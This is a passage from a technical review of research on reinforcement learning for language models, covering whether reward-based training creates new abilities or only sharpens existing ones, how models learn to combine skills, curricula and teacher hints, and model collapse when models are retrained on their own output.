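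Mixing in graphs with five branches of five points solved the problem, with no change to the algorithm and no partial credit. A model trained only on these smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. Not all smaller graphs helped. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up a single link. Neither strategy works on the large graph. Mixing all the sizes together also worked, so developers don't have to guess which size will help.

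Results on ordinary programming problems are weaker. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on chains of related problems with training on unrelated problems across the same range of difficulty. The chains brought only mild benefits, which depended strongly on how the researchers designed the curriculum and balanced the rewards.

### Replications and transfer

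Sun and colleagues saw the same long plateau and sudden rise in three other runs, two with the 4B model (on REGEX and on a physics programming task) and one with Nemotron-14B on HAS. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. These runs replicate the sudden rise better than the start from zero, because the 4B model could already solve some of the REGEX and physics problems.

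The tests of transfer also used the physics task, in which the model writes a program to predict where balls bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The training set contained 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as rotating containers, moving containers and several balls at once. With pass/fail reward throughout, the share of programs passing every test jumped to about 70% near step 200. Sun and colleagues then tried the model on new problems:

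| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| As hard as the training problems | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that transfer was better than in their earlier study of mathematics because combining features may be fairly easy in code. A program can merge the part that handles a rotating container with the part that handles gravity.

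They interpret the failure on periodic motion as an inability to find a different kind of solution. This is uncertain, because an exact simulator should handle a repeating path like any other, and the trained programs may have been too inaccurate over many bounces. Either way, these tests measure how far a skill transfers when the model had some of it before training, so they don't show whether the skill it learned from zero on HAS would transfer equally well.

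### Why learning arrives all at once

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied sudden learning in small models. They trained the models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they had complete control over what the models saw before RL. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A key can also fail by chance, so the best strategy for a reliable lock is to try the key twice and then switch. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching in time, then applied GRPO with a pass/fail reward.

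Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch tools for any of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Reward apparently strengthened a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. HAS puzzles also share a single method, which may be why the model mastered the whole family at once.

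Whether a run succeeded depended on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. The researchers could estimate this number from the base model before training:

| Expected groups with a successful switch | Chance that the run learns to switch |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 35 | 50% |
| 80 | 90% |

These thresholds depend on the game and the training settings, so it is a coincidence that 35 is also the rough estimate for the DELTA plateau. But the count explains why similar runs can end so differently, and why more training can make an apparently impossible skill learnable. When only 1 in 232 decisions in the training games showed the switch, no run on the normal budget learned it, and training made the model even less likely to switch. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

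Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical account of the plateau. They analyze problems that require chains of steps, where mastering short chains makes slightly longer ones learnable. The model improves steadily if the lengths increase gradually, but if there is a large gap between lengths, its performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps. They found the same contrast in experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths. The theory assumes that the model can already perform each step, so it does not explain how a model could learn a step it lacks.

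### A few solutions from a teacher

Competition mathematics usually offers only a final answer to check, which leaves little room for partial credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead used a teacher model to help with problems near the limit of what the learner could solve. Their method, boundary-aware curriculum training, had three rounds, each with three stages:

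1. The learner attempted every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed.
2. The teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems. The learner had solved some of these only after more than 32 attempts and the rest not at all. It then trained on the solutions by supervised fine-tuning.
3. The learner trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones but also enough that it could sometimes solve.

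Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Mean pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model separately, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 unsolved in total, so they must have lost 38 that the base models had solved. ProRL, by contrast, lost far more problems than it gained.

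For Qwen3-8B, however, plain RLVR had the higher pass@256 on AIME 2025 (36.7% versus 33.3%) and MATH500 (96.4% versus 94.8%).

The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 0% of AIME 2024 on its first attempt, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 23.2% in Zhu and Han's *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026). The prompt, a length limit, or something else about the test may have lowered the larger model's score. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly. Even after 256 failures on a problem, a model's success rate on it could be as high as about 1.2%.

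Cai and colleagues did not report how well the learners would have done with the teacher's solutions alone. Zhu and Han made a similar comparison, using 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times in a row. After 1,200 steps of plain GRPO on 2,000 problems that included these, the model still failed more than 75% of the 147 in eight attempts each. Putting the first quarter of a teacher's solution in the prompt as a hint immediately raised the original model's pass@8 on the 147 problems from 2.2% to 34.0%.

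Zhu and Han then trained the model on 128 of these problems, shortening the hints as it succeeded until it often worked without any. On 90 AIME problems, pass@256 was 57.8% for the base model, 60.0% after plain GRPO and 70.0% after training with hints. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the teacher's solutions to the same 128 problems raised its average pass@1 across nine benchmarks by 3.0 points, while training with hints and reward raised it by 10.5. In single attempts, then, most of the gain came from practice that the hints made possible. However, fine-tuning on only 128 solutions is a weak version of distillation.

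Other work finds that hints restore the training signal. In *POPE* (2026), adding guidance on hard problems to a mixed training set raised pass@1 on those problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. *AutoScaffold* (2026) describes a run in which longer hints produced at least one success on 55% to 60% of the problems the model had previously failed every time.

### Outside help and the meaning of "new"

A skeptic can object that in all these experiments someone supplied information the model lacked, and that training only built on partial successes the model could already produce. This is a fair objection to the claim that pass/fail reward alone is enough on a hard task, since training with only that reward stalled in both DELTA and the graph task.

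The objection is strongest against the teacher methods. Supervised training on a teacher's solution can teach steps that the learner would almost never write. Even a solution given only as a hint steers the learner toward a particular approach. The resulting model still partly approximates text written by the teacher.

Partial credit supplies much less. A test score measures how many tapes the program handled correctly, but doesn't show how to recover when a pattern breaks. The model wrote every HAS program it learned from. It started from partial successes, as any policy-gradient method must, but small improvements led to complete solutions that the starting model had not produced in 128 attempts. The graph experiment used neither a teacher nor partial credit, although the researchers had to supply easier graphs of a suitable kind.

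Whether DELTA shows a new ability depends on how "new" is defined. If a new ability is one that the base model doesn't show within a stated number of attempts, DELTA is clear evidence of expansion at k = 128. It doesn't show what would happen at k = 8,192, the number of attempts the base model needed to solve all the dice puzzles in *The Invisible Leash?*. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments also show that a model may be able to learn a skill with a larger training budget that it can't learn with a smaller one.

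DELTA shows much less if "new" means a method the model had never encountered. State machines for finding patterns are standard computer science, and the starting model proposed one in its failed answer. Through reward, it learned to carry out a known idea reliably in an unfamiliar language. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports something similar for Olympiad mathematics, where a bonus for novelty helped a model solve problems it never solved with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the solutions the paper examines, the model succeeded by recovering from mistakes partway through, without using any new mathematical tools.

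Anyone defending the wider approximation claim, which counts the puzzles, tests and hints as data, would have to predict that partial credit works for HAS but not PREPEND, or that REGEX is a useful stepping stone and COMPR is not. Sun and colleagues explained the second difference only after seeing it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made successful predictions, but they needed the base model's exact probability of success, which they could calculate because their models and games were small. For HAS, 128 failed attempts give only an upper limit on that probability, which isn't enough to predict whether a run will succeed.

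## Experiments that control which skills a model has before reinforcement learning

Nobody could check how well DELTA's model already knew state machines before reinforcement learning. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by first teaching a model the relevant skills, or by pretraining a small model on text they chose. They can then compare what reinforcement learning produces with the training they know came before it.

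In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one or two strategies for an invented kind of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning then made the models better at carrying out these strategies and at choosing between them, but the researchers saw no new strategies.

### One problem solved both ways

The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Each problem gives the numbers 0 to 10 new names in random order, so that the model can't rely on familiar sums. In one example, e10 stands for 7, e2 for 3, e8 for 10 and e5 for 4. The model has to start with e10, add e2, add e8 and multiply by e5.

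| Forward reasoning | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|
| Start with 7 | Call the unknown result y |
| Add 3: 10 | Undo the multiplication by 4: 3y, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves 1 |
| Add 10: 20, which leaves 9 | Undo the addition of 10: 3y − 10 |
| Multiply by 4: 36, which leaves 3 | Undo the addition of 3: 3y − 13 |
| The name for 3 is e2 | This must equal the starting value, 7, so 3y leaves 9 and y = 3, or e2 |

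Forward reasoning is simpler here because every line contains an actual number. For inversion problems, which give the result and ask for the starting value, backward reasoning is simpler for the same reason.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained three versions of the model on 2,048 worked examples with two to five steps, divided about equally between the two kinds of problem. One version saw only forward solutions, and another saw only backward solutions. The third saw a random mix of the two, with one strategy for each problem. All three solved about 80% of new problems of the same length. The single-strategy models solved nearly all the problems that suited their strategy and roughly 55% to 65% of the others, while the mixed model often picked the less suitable strategy.

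The researchers then trained with GRPO on 1,024 problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows accuracy on new problems of the same length.

| Strategies taught | All problems, before | All problems, after | Evaluation problems, after | Inversion problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
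| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

There are 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time. The single-strategy models did little better than that on long problems that did not suit their strategy, even after reinforcement learning.

### Selecting a strategy and improving it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish two ways reward helped. In strategy selection, the model learns which of its strategies to use for each kind of problem. In strategy improvement, it learns to carry out a strategy more reliably. Selection took about 40 training steps, but accuracy kept rising well after that. The backward-only model had no other strategy to select, so its rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems came entirely from strategy improvement.

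Improvement also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. When reinforcement learning instead used problems with two to five steps, the mixed model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 91.5% on long evaluation problems, but only from 27.1% to 32.2% on long inversion problems. The model had learned to select a strategy without getting much better at inversion, the harder of the two. The single-strategy models became slightly worse.

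The KL formula would lead us to expect this selection. For each problem, the strategy that succeeds more often gains probability, and a model that uses only one strategy has no alternative to shift toward. The trained model still draws on its earlier data, but it no longer reproduces the mixture of strategies in that data.

The experiment controls what the models write more tightly than what they have learned. Qwen's pretraining data surely included examples of people undoing arithmetic operations. But after 20 passes through forward solutions, the forward-only model probably almost never produced a backward one, so reward had little backward reasoning to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether longer training on challenging problems could produce new strategies. Pass@k wouldn't reveal much on this task either, because 32 random guesses have about a 95% chance of including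 the right answer.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also changed the mix of problems during reinforcement learning, so that 75% or 90% were evaluation problems. Accuracy stayed near perfect, and the share of forward solutions rose to match the new mix. A habit can therefore become more common after reinforcement learning because more of the training problems call for it. They suggest that this could help explain why models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero increasingly recheck their own work.

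### The dispute over combining skills

A model that learns no new strategy might still learn to combine old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that this is how reward teaches new skills. Their model has to predict how functions transform a string. For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses the string, then g turns "ab" into "aabb", and f(g("ab")) is "bbaa".

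In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues first taught a model individual functions by next-token prediction, then applied reinforcement learning. When the model practiced only single functions, it became very good at them but could not combine them, whereas practicing simple combinations taught it to handle more complex ones. The paper's Hugging Face page lists 500,000 training problems each at Levels 1 and 2, and a test set at Level 8.

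The ability also carried over to a second task, where the model had never practiced combinations with reinforcement learning, but only if it had already learned that task's individual skills. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data produced neither result. They think pessimistic conclusions from pass@k apply only to tasks on which the base model already does well.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested combining skills, by chaining arithmetic problems so that each answer feeds into the next. In a two-part example, an unknown number times 5 is 5, so the number is 1. That answer plus a second unknown is 1, so the second unknown is 0. Supervised training included two-part problems for one version of their model and only separate problems for another. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version trained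 on two-part problems improved greatly, while the other did not improve at all, even though it could solve the separate parts.

This contradicts a simple reading of Yuan and colleagues, in which a model needs only the separate skills and some reward for combining them. Three other studies help show where the disagreement lies.

### Practicing skills separately

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares several authors with DELTA, tested whether models combine mathematical skills that they practice separately. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 computer-generated problems at a time, each requiring a particular method. In one experiment, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor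 into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on this combination. In another experiment, accuracy on rotating polygons rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, and accuracy on matching patterns of letters rose from 6% to 22%. But in most experiments, accuracy on problems that combined two skills improved little. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain considerably.

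OMEGA also contains problems on which the practiced method fails. For example, a model that has learned to find polynomial roots by testing fractions has to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x = 4, which has no rational solution. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns this into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problem types of this kind. It clearly improved on only one, by 10 points, and there the model was still using the old method on variants simple enough for it to work. On another type, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%, perhaps because it strengthened the familiar method too much. These results agree with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' finding that reward does not readily produce a new strategy.

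*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares separate and combined practice. Its tasks involve data structures, which are ways programs arrange stored information. A single-operation task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

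They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on combined tasks, with the same number of training steps. Problems had lengths of 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in testing. He and colleagues used three kinds of combination:

- **One skill repeated**, such as a series of insertions. Training on single operations helped slightly.
- **Several skills in sequence**, such as insertions mixed with deletions. Training on single operations helped little or not at all, and the same was true for an OLMo and a Llama model.
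- **Branches that later merge**, where a step needs several earlier results. The model trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero as problems grew, although it could do almost every separate operation.

Training on combined tasks produced much better results on all three, and the model mostly kept or improved its ability to do single operations. A small test in which models had to call software tools showed the same asymmetry.

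Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each operation right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 30 operations correctly only about 55% of the time. He and colleagues also prove that doing well on single operations guarantees little or nothing about combined tasks if those tasks lead to situations that are rare or absent in single-operation practice. Conversely, if an early mistake always spoils the final answer, a model that does well on combined tasks must also get the first operation right. The comparison slightly favors combined tasks, though, because each one gives the model practice on several operations instead of one.

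### Practicing some combinations but not others

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles, using GRPO without any supervised stage. Each training puzzle gives three or four numbers to combine into a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

The models then solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six, given 32 attempts at each. A model could solve longer puzzles just by repeating a familiar procedure more times, so the researchers also tested for new combinations. They removed every training puzzle built on the form A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The 1.5B model still learned to use these forms, starting with the shortest.

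The base model could already write all the missing forms, but it rarely used them in puzzles where they were correct, even with 512 times the sampling budget. So the model learned from reward when to use a form rather than how to write it. This resembles strategy selection, except that the model learned when to use forms it had never practiced in training.

Some forms remained difficult. The 1.5B model answered correctly 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B)/(C − D), but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that the second form is harder because the model has to commit to the division before it has worked out the denominator.

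### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Combinations taught before RL | Combinations practiced during RL | Harder or new combinations after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (OMEGA) | None | None | Little improvement on most |
| He and colleagues | None | None | Little or no improvement |
| He and colleagues | None | Several operations | Large improvement |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | None | Failed |
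| Yuan and colleagues | None | Simple | Succeeded |
| Park and colleagues | None | Other forms | Succeeded |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | No improvement |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large improvement |

"None" in the second column means that the researchers taught no combinations themselves. All these models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text and code, which contain many multi-step problems and nested functions.

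Across the studies, rewarding separate skills rarely taught a model to combine them. When reinforcement learning included combinations, models usually learned from them. The exception was Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model that had previously seen only separate problems. At least three features of that experiment could explain why the model didn't learn.

Its easiest combined problems had three parts, with up to two steps each, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model could start by combining two functions. Starting with three-part problems meant the model had no easy first stage like the smaller mazes that made the large ones learnable. Two-part examples in supervised training may have filled that gap.

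The reward may also have been too noisy. A model that guesses randomly among 11 answers gets at least one of eight attempts right in about 53% of groups. GRPO would then often reinforce a lucky guess even though the model hadn't combined the parts correctly. In the string task, the model was very unlikely to guess the whole output.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 1,024 reinforcement learning problems and changed only a small set of added weights, while Yuan and colleagues released 500,000 problems for each level. The narrow supervised training might also have made the smaller model less likely to depart from the format of its examples. Adding two-part problems to the reinforcement learning stage would show whether the model needed written solutions or only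 an easier place to start, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not report that test.

### Combining ordinary mathematics problems

Training on combined problems can also help outside invented tasks. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. For example, the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3 are 2 and 5, which add up to 7. The combined problem calls this sum X, defines Y as X − 6, and uses Y in place of the number 1 in an algebra question.

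Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 16.6% across four mathematics benchmarks after training on 12,000 ordinary problems, and 18.8% after training on 12,000 combined problems made from the same collection. Training on ordinary problems, then chains of two, then chains of three raised the average to 26.3%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the average was 15.5% with ordinary problems and nearly double that, 30.1%, with combined ones. That gain is hard to interpret because a 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.7% with ordinary training, so the larger model's ordinary run seems to have gone badly.

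Some of the gain probably comes from the combined problems being harder, rather than from combination itself. During ordinary training of the 4B model, the share of problems it solved on every attempt rose to about 75%, and these problems no longer provided any training signal. Combining them made them hard enough to be useful again. Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved a model's performance by 6.6 percentage points on combined problems and 2.3 points on the original ones. Ordinary mathematics problems already require combining several skills, so practice on them may also teach a model to combine them.

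### Controlling everything a model reads

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated all of the pretraining data themselves, so they knew what it contained. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models further with GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if the model also got every intermediate step right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

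On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems the model trained on. On harder problems, the result depended on the training range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities when the training problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do and pretraining has left room for improvement.

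This would reconcile Yue and colleagues' results on familiar mathematics with the gains in DELTA. But part of the contrast arises because the base model's pass@128 within the pretraining range was already close to its maximum, so reinforcement learning could raise it almost no further. The results on harder problems are more informative because the researchers know that pretraining contained no problems of that length.

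In another experiment, researchers pretrained all the models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. The pretraining problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school, had only two operations, and the researchers varied how common they were. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve harder problems in that setting. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

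So the model needed prior training on the basic elements of the new setting, but not on its difficult problems. This supports Yuan and colleagues' view, and in this experiment the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. On the easier problems, the model mostly reproduced solution structures it had learned in the first setting. On the harder ones, it produced more structures that differed from those. Although 1% is a small share, it was about 100 million tokens of two-operation problems if the researchers counted it in tokens.

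Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to learn by predicting more specialized text. They divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the model did better with a shorter period of mid-training and most of the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems. Written solutions therefore seemed most useful for problems like those in the text, while reward helped the model solve longer ones.

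### Reward before or after written solutions

The order of training also affects whether reinforcement learning appears to sharpen a model or expand what it can do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them from high-quality mathematics text. They saved copies of the model during pretraining and trained each copy in several ways: reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning on one written solution per problem, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on the same problems.

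After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning without any of the written solutions used for fine-tuning gave a higher pass@1 than fine-tuning alone, and about the same pass@1 as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

The gain at 4 billion tokens is a best case. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the blog version from February, repeated the early runs with four random seeds and reported the best one. Other seeds brought no improvement. In one failed run, the training reward looked nearly the same as in a successful run, but pass@32 on GSM8K fell. Results became reliable after about 10 billion tokens.

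When the model learned directly from reward, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, which is expansion at k = 32. When it learned from written solutions first, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned how to solve these problems from the written solutions, so reinforcement learning made it more consistent.

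From 10 billion tokens onward, however, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. They look different mainly because they are compared with different starting models. Both routes expanded what the pretrained copy could solve, although reinforcement learning only sharpened the model that had already been fine-tuned. The test also stopped at 32 attempts, and some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than that to overtake their trained versions.

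A separate supervised stage can't be the only cause of sharpening, because Yue and colleagues also found it when they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen may have sharpened because its pretraining data already contained many worked solutions, which would have had much the same effect as supervised fine-tuning.

Training on written solutions also had advantages. The dataset contained an average of about 23 solutions per problem, and models fine-tuned on all of them beat the reward-only models on GSM8K at pass@8 and pass@32. Bansal and colleagues consider this comparison unrealistic because few datasets have so many solutions. Fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged, much as Shenfeld and colleagues found. When the researchers averaged the two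 kinds of update at every step, the model kept its general abilities and reached a higher pass@32 than with any other method that used one solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower.

On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reward alone raised the original model's scores by 5% to 10%, but they stayed below those from supervised training. A larger model with 4 billion parameters started from a higher score, but it gained no more from reward, and the gap remained. When the smaller model's pretraining included an additional 10 billion tokens of math-rich text, reward alone matched fine-tuning on one solution per problem, although fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning still did better. Over a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so even this reward-only model had first learned from written solutions.

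## Models retrained on their own filtered output

A model can write its own solutions and then learn to imitate them by next-token prediction, with no reward in the objective. The result depends mainly on what other data the model trains on and whether bad solutions are removed first.

### Repeated copying without a filter

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied a chain of language models, each trained on text that the previous one generated. They first fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on the task from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate the 64 tokens following each 64-token block of the training text, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the chain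 for nine generations.

The models got worse at predicting real articles when none of the original text was kept. The paper describes the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which apparently means that perplexity rose by that much. In a second experiment, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

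Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about architecture, and the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. Early on, the models lose rare material, and later they converge to a distribution unlike the original, often with much less variety. Over the generations, the models wrote more text that the first model was likely to produce, but also more that it would almost never have produced.

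The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random. This favors common text in every generation, so it probably sped up the narrowing.

Random sampling can cause narrowing too. Suppose the data follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ². Draw n samples, call their mean m, and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood:

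new variance = (1/n) · sum of (xᵢ − m)²

On average, the samples' squared distance from the true mean is σ². But m is the point closest to these particular samples, and its own squared distance from the true mean averages σ²/n. Subtracting this gives

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

Each round of refitting multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, which is 0.99 when n = 100. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the expected variance remains (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

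Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but does not prevent collapse. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) points out that the expected variance then stays constant while the expected standard deviation still shrinks. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The expected variance can stay constant despite this because a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. With 100 samples per round, a typical run loses nearly two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

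Drawing more samples slows the loss of variance. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance survives only if the number of samples, n, grows faster than linearly from round to round. Each round removes roughly 1/n of the remaining variance. If n grows linearly, as 100, 200, 300 and so on, the sum 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/300 + … grows without limit, so the variance still shrinks toward zero.

Each bell curve in the chain fits its own training data as well as a bell curve can, so the claim that a model approximates its training data holds at every step. The last model may still have little in common with the original data.

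### Adding to the original data instead of replacing it

In these chains, each new dataset replaces the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that synthetic text on the internet instead accumulates alongside older text. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on that dataset alone or on all the datasets so far.

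Replacing the original stories with model output raised the loss on real stories in every setup tested. Adding the output to the existing data kept the loss the same or lowered it. Because this also gave later models more data, a further experiment used purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which suggests that the original stories mattered as well as the amount of data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these "real" stories, so the original data helped limit the decline even though no person wrote it.

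The protection was weaker for images of faces. Accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

A linear model shows why keeping old data helps. Call the error after the first fit c. If each round replaces the data, it adds another c, so the error after n rounds is n · c. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the dataset in round i, which reduces its contribution to the squared error to c/i². The total is

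error after n rounds = c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If a linear model trains repeatedly on its own output and keeps the data from all earlier rounds, its error never exceeds c · π²/6, or about 1.64c, where c is the error after the first round. After 100 rounds, the error is about 1.63c, compared with 100c if each round's data replaces the earlier data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result beyond linear models.

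*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) defines collapse more broadly than Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count only error that keeps growing. It counts any lasting disadvantage compared with training on an equally large dataset of purely real data. By that definition, it finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The two results seem to conflict because a model can meet the broader definition without meeting the narrower one. The paper also finds that collapse is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

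Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers for *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of model collapse. They expect models trained on accumulating web data to lose rare material, though they can't tell how much or how quickly. They don't expect these models' error to become catastrophic or grow endlessly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation experiments, so the paper is partly a defense of earlier work.

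Accumulation does not help every kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard smoothness assumptions, models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. They believe neural networks mostly satisfy these assumptions, at least approximately. But they also construct families of distributions in which the first model is excellent and the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though the original data are still in the training set.

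By late 2026, the debate was mostly about the conditions under which models collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says that the outcome of recursive training depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and how the sample size changes. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) lists accumulating data and verifying it as ways to prevent collapse, but notes that selecting biased data can speed it up.

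### What a filter does to the distribution

Suppose a filter accepts output y with probability a(y), and the next model fits the accepted outputs exactly. Retraining then multiplies each output's probability by a(y) and rescales the results to sum to one, and the effect compounds with each round. Eysenbach and Zhang's formula does the same multiplication and rescaling, with the reward in place of a(y).

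Suppose a model has two methods for solving a kind of problem. It uses the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the filter accepts 50% of solutions by the first method and 90% by the second. If training changes how often the model uses each method but not how well it carries them out, each round multiplies the odds of the second method by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Share using the second method |
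|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 10 | 98% |

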